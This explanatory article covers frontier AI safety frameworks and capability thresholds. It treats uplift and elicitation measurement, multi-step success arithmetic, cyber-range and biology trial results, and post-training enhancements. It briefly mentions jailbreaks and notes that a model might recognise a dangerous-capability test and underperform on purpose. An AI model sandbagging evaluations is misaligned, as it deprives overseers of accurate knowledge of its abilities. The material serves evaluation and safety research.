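# AI models just below a dangerous capability: why small gains matter and where safety thresholds should sit

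## What does it mean for a model to be close to a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is an ability that could seriously help someone cause mass harm, or that would let an AI model cause such harm itself. Developers most often discuss help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the automation of AI research. A model is close to a dangerous capability when it lacks the ability today but would gain it with modest further effort.

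A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models sets out which abilities it regards as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will put in place if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds.

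A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protections before training, use or release continues. Developers first set these thresholds voluntarily, but lawmakers have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. A signatory can therefore always ask how close its model is to the next tier.

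### Testing for an ability

Evaluators cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they test for dangerous capabilities with stand-in tasks. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, sets out one procedure. Evaluators first pick tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous ability, so that a model unable to do them very likely lacks the ability. They then have to show that the model cannot do the tasks even when people try hard to get it to, as an attacker with full access to the model might. These efforts, called elicitation, can include fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), better prompts, added tools, or several copies of the model working together. Without elicitation, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

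Other evaluations use human participants to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. METR suggests giving technical non-experts safe tasks that require similar skills and comparing their performance with and without the model. For example, if 10% of people finish the task without the model and 25% finish it with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

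How close a model seems to a dangerous capability depends heavily on what "unaided" means. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could show different amounts of uplift against each baseline, so a model that is close to one company's threshold may not be close to another's.

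### Ability and probability of harm

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might limit how many percentage points a release can add to the chance that criminals use the system to do a given amount of damage.

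Safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use of a capable model, can change the risk a model poses without changing its ability. For example, if a company offers a model to a few hundred vetted researchers and later opens it to everyone, the risk rises even though the model's ability stays the same. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers of safeguards: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that get around the other protections).

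None of those four layers comes with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer. Frameworks therefore cover theft as well as misuse, and eleven of the twelve that METR reviewed include security for the weights.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company with a numerical limit to meet has a reason to produce low ones. The researchers therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk to accept, trace the pathways by which a model could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable amount. That level becomes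 the capability threshold, and the developer pairs it with safeguards that should bring the risk back down.

In 2024 the same authors found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on risk. If so, the capability thresholds of that period rested on judgement, and a model just below one was close to somebody's best guess about where danger begins.

Regulators also use a third, much cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure and forecast early but is a poor proxy for risk.

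### The main thresholds

The names companies give their thresholds don't always refer to the same kind of thing. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) now refers to a set of protections, while CB-1 and CB-2 refer to abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as the production of non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively. High and Critical come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table gives OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels as METR quoted them in December 2025.

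| Name | What it refers to | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | A set of protections: classifiers, access controls, testing by friendly attackers, security controls | Anthropic maintains or improves these for models at CB-1 |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | ASL-3 protections or better |
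| CB-2 (Anthropic) | The ability to stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses |
| High (OpenAI) | Abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Abilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm, without ready precedent | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
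| Critical capability levels (Google DeepMind) | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path, if nobody took countermeasures | Security for the weights and limits on deployment |

Google DeepMind defines its levels partly by a model's abilities and partly by the risk they create. Its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", and no one can judge that harm from a model's test results alone.

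Developers also revise the definitions. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has already changed its CB-2 threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and at damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July edition set it at the ability to replace world-leading specialists, and lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company terms, records that Anthropic presented the new definition as a clarification, not a substantive change. Even if that is right, a new definition can move a threshold closer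 to or further from a model that hasn't changed.

### Three kinds of distance

People often describe a model as close to a dangerous capability without specifying how they measure closeness. OpenAI described early versions of deep research, its tool for long research tasks, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That could mean the tool scored just below some threshold, that a little extra work would push it over, or that the next version would cross it within months.

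The gap in test score is the easiest of these to measure. METR's template lists results for 2024 models on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 percent and its older GPT-4o 57.4 percent. If a developer set its threshold at the expert score, the two models would be about 6 and 22 points short. The testers had already raised performance somewhat by sampling 32 answers to each question and taking the most common one. On the other hand, the o1-preview figure comes from a version with safeguards, which may have lowered its score. These scores don't measure how hard it would be to gain the missing points. A model might lose 20 points because it cannot look anything up, which a search tool would fix, or because it does not understand the subject, which might take a much larger model to fix.

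One measure of a model's distance from a dangerous capability is the money and skill someone would need to close the gap. There is usually more than one way to do this. If C(r) is the money and skill that route r requires, the distance is the minimum of C(r) over all the routes that work. Evaluators can only try some of the routes, so the least demanding one they find that works gives an upper bound on the distance, and an attacker may know an easier one.

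The gap in time is how long it will be until a model has the capability, either through improvements to the current model or in its successor. It depends on how quickly people work and what they have already started.

These three measures can rank the same two models differently. Take an invented example, with a test on which some score marks the dangerous level:

- Model A scores 20 points below the bar. A software tool that costs $5,000 would take it to the bar, and one engineer could build the tool in two weeks.
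- Model B scores 5 points below the bar. No tool or fine-tuning helps, and only a new training run, at $100 million and four months, would close the gap.

Model B is four times closer to the dangerous capability by test score, but A is 20,000 times closer by cost and is also ahead on time. A is closer in the sense that matters for safety, because a great many people can find $5,000 and an engineer, while very few organizations can pay for B's training run.

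Which model is closer can also depend on whether we measure cost or time. Suppose the tool for A still costs only $5,000 but takes one person eight months to build. B would then get there first if its developer started the run today. Which measure matters more depends on who is making the effort. A small group with bad intentions has more time than money, so A is still the model within its reach. B's developer has the money and should be preparing for what it will have in four months. In general, a model's distance to a threshold is the least further effort, in money, skill or time, that a particular actor would need to take it from its present ability to the threshold.

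Some thresholds already count what a model can do with additions such as tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, explains why the company placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judges that Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened software and turn them into working attacks without human steering, but only "with the right tools and access". On that reading, testing the model without those additions would not measure the capability that the threshold covers.

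### What should trigger protections?

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release or store a model under lighter protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This requires the developer to show that a model is far enough below them, which gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

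By November, Anthropic had declared its current AI research threshold met based on "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed in existing ones, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met that threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on either an observed or an expected rate of progress.

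OpenAI has also moved its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model passes from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. Later that month, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company's leaders proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Developers can only do this if they can tell when a model is approaching a threshold.

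Protections could depend on what a model has already been shown to do or on what someone could soon get it to do. A rule based on demonstrated ability uses evidence that everyone can inspect, and it spares users restrictions on models that may never become dangerous. But it would leave model A unprotected until somebody built the $5,000 tool. A rule based on what someone could soon get a model to do would cover model A, though it needs some limit on the effort it counts, because with enough money and time almost any model can lead to a dangerous one.

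## Why can a small gain in capability produce a large gain in danger?

Causing mass harm usually takes many steps, and a failure at any one of them can end the attempt. A model that becomes slightly more reliable at every step can therefore become much more likely to complete them all. A modest improvement can also help a person complete the one step they could not manage before, or slightly raise the chance of success for each of a very large number of people.

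### The arithmetic of multi-step tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. If success at one step doesn't change the chances at the others, the model finishes the task with probability p to the power n. For a ten-step task, raising p from 80% to 90% more than triples the chance of finishing, from 11% to 35%.

The effect is stronger for longer tasks. For small changes, raising p by 1% of its value raises the chance of finishing an n-step task by about n% of its value. The table shows this for tasks of 10 and 32 steps, with and without one retry per step.

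| Success per step | 10 steps | 10 steps, one retry each | 32 steps | 32 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | 72% | 99.7% |

Small gains matter most within a fairly narrow range of per-step reliability. On a 32-step task, the chance of finishing rises from 10% to 90% as per-step reliability rises from about 93% to 99.7%. A model below that range can improve a great deal and still almost never finish, while a model above it already finishes nearly every time.

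*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, s. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is 99.5% reliable has an even chance of finishing one of about 138. The second model would score only half a percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks twice as long.

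The researchers also measured this on a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for the sum of the numbers for a sequence of words. With accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the simple formula, those results correspond to roughly 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps.

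Real tasks follow the formula only roughly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fitted METR's results for AI agents reasonably well. Agents are models that act through tools over many steps, and the minutes are those a human would need for the same work. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter.

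By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves across 36 combinations of model and task, and the p-to-the-n curve fitted best in 28. Most of the evidence therefore supports the formula as a first approximation, though in the other eight combinations performance dropped sharply at some length instead of declining steadily.

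### Retries and error correction

An attacker, or a model working alone, can often retry a failed step. If a step allows k independent tries, it fails only when all k fail, so the chance of success rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k. One retry per step raises the chance of completing a step from 80% to 96%, and of completing a ten-step task from 11% to 66%. For the model at 90% per step, the chance of completing the same task rises from 35% to 90%. Retries reduce the better model's relative advantage from more than three times to about 1.4 times, but they make both models far more dangerous.

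Someone can also repeat the whole attempt. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. At 35% per attempt, they give almost 99%.

Learning to notice and correct mistakes can be a small gain that makes a model much more likely to finish a long task. A model that succeeds at each step half the time has about a 0.1% chance of finishing ten steps. If the same model can recognise its failures and make up to four tries at each step, the chance rises to 52%, although it is no better at any single try. METR's researchers read through failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which had tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Ord noted that human success rates in METR's data fall more slowly with task length than they would if the failure rate were constant, and suggested that people may be better than models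 at repairing earlier errors.

These calculations assume that tries are independent, but often they aren't. A model that fails because it doesn't understand something will probably fail the same way next time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

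An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's record of its own earlier answers and found that it made more mistakes on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

After some failures, a person can't try again. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a failed experiment may use up material the person can't replace.

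### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take humans 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

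A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete.

We can estimate the reliability per step behind these results by treating the 32 steps as equally difficult and independent. A 30% chance of finishing requires about 96.3% reliability per step, because 0.963 to the power 32 is about 0.3. A 60% chance requires about 98.4%. Under these assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the rate of complete attacks.

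Ten runs are too few to estimate these figures precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a per-step success rate of 92% to 98.7%. The improvement between checkpoints could also be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of their 20 combined runs succeeded, the newer one would have at least 6 of those 9 successes about 18% of the time.

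The steps are probably not equal or independent either. If Opus 4.6 had faced 32 equal, independent steps and each run had stopped at its first failure, its average of 16 steps would imply about 95% reliability per step. At that rate, it should have finished about two runs in ten, but it finished none. Bad luck could explain this, since a model with that reliability would finish none about 9% of the time. It could also be that a few hard steps stopped Opus 4.6 every time, in which case Mythos Preview did better mainly because it could get past them.

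The Last Ones also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can fail and try again. Another set of tests, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, suggests that long attacks remained difficult. Models completed a substantial fraction of its realistic attack tasks, but their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in.

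### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

The same calculation is central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. A dangerous ability that appeared this way would come with little warning, because results from smaller models would show no trend to extrapolate.

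Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth and predictable. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, which both give a question full credit or none.

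The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out abilities appearing suddenly.

Even if the scoring explains a jump in measured ability, the danger may jump too, because many harms are all-or-nothing. An attacker who gets through 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has not taken over the whole network. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument matters more for how much warning we get. If the underlying ability improves smoothly, evaluators can track it with a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed, while the rate of complete success is still zero. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed half the steps on average, which is a useful warning even though it doesn't tell us how hard the remaining steps are.

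### The missing step

The steps toward causing harm usually differ in difficulty, and help matters most at the step an actor can't do. Carter Musheno explains this with an image of ladders and gates in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. Most actors already have some of the rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones.

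If each step in the earlier formula has its own probability, the overall chance is the product of those probabilities, so raising one of them by some factor raises the overall chance by the same factor. Improving a step from 90% to 100% would multiply the overall chance by only about 1.1, while improving a step that starts at 1% could in principle multiply it by 100.

For example, suppose someone faces ten steps and has a 90% chance at nine of them but only a 1% chance at the tenth:

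- Without help, the overall chance of success is about 0.4%.
- If a model raises the nine easy steps to 99%, the overall chance is about 0.9%.
- If a model leaves those alone and raises the hard step to 50%, the overall chance is about 19%.

A test that averaged performance over all ten steps would show a larger gain from the first kind of help (about 8 points, against 5 for the second), even though the second kind is far more dangerous. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold reflects this concern by focusing on whether a model can replace scarce specialists.

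Different actors are missing different steps. In recent work cited by CSIS, researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. This took experts, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory work, so the AI would be of little use to a novice. A well-equipped laboratory can already do most of the other steps and could gain much more from it. Some missing steps are physical, such as obtaining the centrifuges to enrich uranium, which a model can't supply even if it can explain how enrichment works.

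### Small chances and many people

A model can greatly raise the chance that somebody causes harm even if it raises each person's chance by only a tiny amount. If N people try and each succeeds with probability q, the expected number of successes is N × q. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose 1,000 people try to cause some harm and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 63%. Each person is still unlikely to succeed, and a study of ordinary size would not detect the change in each person's chance.

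A model can also increase the number of people able to try. Suppose skill at some task follows a bell curve and the task requires someone four standard deviations above average. About 32 people in a million qualify. If a model lowers the requirement by half a standard deviation, that rises to about 233 in a million, about seven times as many. When few people have an ability, each further reduction of the same size adds more people than the last.

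This is why CSIS treats an increase in the number of people who can cause a harm as one sign that a capability has become significantly dangerous. This increase may already be happening in cybersecurity. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. It argues that simple test settings are no longer adequate for these agents and that assessments should now include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

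The argument from numbers has two weak points. Nobody knows how many people would seriously try to cause mass harm, and there may be very few. Their attempts may also all fail for one shared reason. If all 1,000 people lack the same material, a better model won't help any of them until one finds a way to get it. The expected number of successes is then still N × q, but q is close to zero for everyone.

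### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that offers a test of these arguments. The trial split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block some biology questions.

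Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that nobody would make anything dangerous. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). On this measure, there was no sign that the models helped.

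The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. They had not originally planned this analysis, and the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

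The researchers' own model put the gain on the three-task sequence at a factor of only 1.32, again with a wide interval. If the tasks were independent and the gains multiplied, a factor of 1.4 on each would give nearly 3. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the same people tended to succeed at every task. In the internet group, about 12% produced the virus and about 18% assembled the DNA. If those successes had been independent, about 2% of the group would have done both, but about three times as many did. When a few capable people account for most of the successes, an AI model can help the others a good deal on separate tasks without many of them completing the whole sequence.

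Assembling DNA may also have held the AI group back. It was the only one of the five tasks on which they did worse than the group without AI, succeeding about 16% of the time compared with 18%. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as those without it. Nobody could complete the full series of tasks without assembling the DNA, however much the models helped with growing cells.

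Similarly, a large gain in the ability to plan does little for someone who can't carry out the plan. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but writing a protocol is one step in the process.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large boost on typical laboratory tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether gains compound, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, or what models could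 do with better tools built around them.

### When another step binds

A step binds when it limits the overall result so tightly that improving the other steps makes little difference. Suppose a task has three steps, and someone has a 70% chance of completing each of the first two and a 5% chance of completing the third. Their overall chance of success is about 2%. A model that raises the first two chances to 90% brings the overall chance to only about 4%, and if the third step were impossible, the overall chance would stay at zero. A real gain in capability therefore adds very little danger if it doesn't improve the binding step.

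The earlier gains matter more once the third step becomes easier. If a later model, a new tool or a skilled accomplice raises the chance of success at that step to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 40%, compared with about 25% without the earlier improvements. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would have seen it go from 2% to 4% to 40%, and might have concluded after the first improvement that better models made almost no difference.

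## How far can a model be improved after it has been tested, and at what cost?

A model may fail a task in a test only because it lacked the right prompt, tool or budget, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and what the same model can do when someone tries harder to get it to succeed. When a model scores just below a threshold, the size of this gap determines whether its actual capability is also below the threshold.

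*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testing can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found the best performance the model can reach. Further training, new agent software or a different way of interacting with the model could let it succeed at tasks it had failed. A model might also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and underperform on purpose.

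When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, which is an easier standard than finding everything it could ever do. How much capability an attacker could add to a tested model, and at what cost, is partly an empirical question.

### A test that badly underestimated a model

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models could exploit security flaws in short programs. Most models failed to solve the problems completely, and the Meta researchers concluded that models needed further work to become proficient. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one set of problems, which was built around a common kind of memory error.

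Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the problems under different conditions. The original test had given the model a whole program and asked for a single answer, with no written reasoning and no chance to check it. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, run the program, inspect it with a debugger, write small scripts and check whether its answer worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.71 with one try and to 1.00 with ten.

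Extra tries explain little of this improvement. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 after twenty tries under the original conditions. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, scoring 0.21 with them and 0.19 without after twenty tries. Smaller models struggled to carry out the whole sequence of tool calls reliably. Some also needed clearer instructions. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a flaw and exploit it raised its best score from 0.26 to 0.72.

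The gains were smaller on a second set of problems, where the tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's twenty-try score from 0.32 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended shortcut. They warned that the problems were isolated puzzles that always contained a flaw, whereas real security research largely consists of working out where to look in a large system. The original test had badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's ability to solve such puzzles, but a perfect score on them did not show that it was a capable attacker.

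### Ways to add ability without retraining

A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after a model's main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of what such enhancements are worth. They sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser, which the model often learns to use through a little fine-tuning.
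- Prompting, for example by including a few solved problems or asking the model to think step by step.
- Agent software, also called scaffolding, which breaks a job into parts, stores notes, passes work between copies of the model and feeds results back to it.
- Choosing among many answers, by a vote or with a second model that rates them.
- Better data for fine-tuning, such as carefully cleaned scientific papers or programming solutions that a computer has checked.

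Choosing among answers, like retrying a failed step, works because with enough attempts, at least one is likely to be correct. It only helps if there is a way to identify the correct one. For mathematics problems, researchers trained a "verifier" to do this. They had a model attempt 7,500 problems many times, then fine-tuned a copy to predict which solutions were correct. On new problems, the original model produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest.

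### Expressing the gain as training compute

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a programming test may not represent the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance, p.
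2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute but with the enhancement added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a new tool performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no tool, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

A direct comparison sometimes gives a minimum for the gain. With the verifier, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat a version with 175 billion that had been fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing the smaller model's training compute more than 26 times.

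In other cases Davidson and colleagues had to estimate from a trend. In one experiment, the verifier was trained on people's checks of each reasoning step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right. This raised performance by about 8 percentage points, from 52%. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute reached 72% without step-by-step feedback, a gain of 20 points. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

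The line's shape is an assumption because it rests on only two data points. If the first tenfold increase in compute had brought 15 of the 20 points, the same 8 points would correspond to only about a 3.4-fold increase in compute.

The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. The one-time cost is the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is the cost of each answer as a multiple of its cost before the improvement.

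| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Thinking step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Agent software that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
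| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Step-by-step feedback for the verifier | About 8 on mathematics | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, as the survey estimates, 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning in the table, at 0.001%, would cost $500. Some enhancements also make a model more expensive to run, but even a 200-fold increase matters little to someone who needs only a few good answers.

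These figures leave out labour, which can be the larger expense. People made 800,000 judgements to provide the step-by-step feedback. At five seconds each, that is about 1,100 hours of work, while the fine-tuning took only about a thousandth of a percent of the training compute.

Enhancements can also make rules based on training compute less effective. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations falls below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. An enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would make it perform on some tasks like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Davidson and colleagues point out that a system for identifying large training runs would not detect the enhancement.

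### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on results from other researchers' papers, often for models that weren't trained in the most efficient way. In the comparison used for step-by-step thinking, the large model was trained on too little data for its size. This made extra training compute look less useful than it was, and so made step-by-step thinking look more valuable. When they repeated the estimate with data from newer models, the gains were smaller.

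The published results may also overstate the typical gain, since researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because extra training hardly improves the score on a particular test, so that any improvement appears equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One estimate, for cleaned data and voting together on a hard mathematics test, was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible and trusted the overall pattern more than any single number.

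Most of the gains were narrow. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but its translations didn't improve significantly. More training compute usually helps with many tasks at once, so an enhancement that helps as much as 20 times the compute on one test rarely helps that much overall. Narrow gains can still make a model dangerous, because an attacker may need to improve only one skill.

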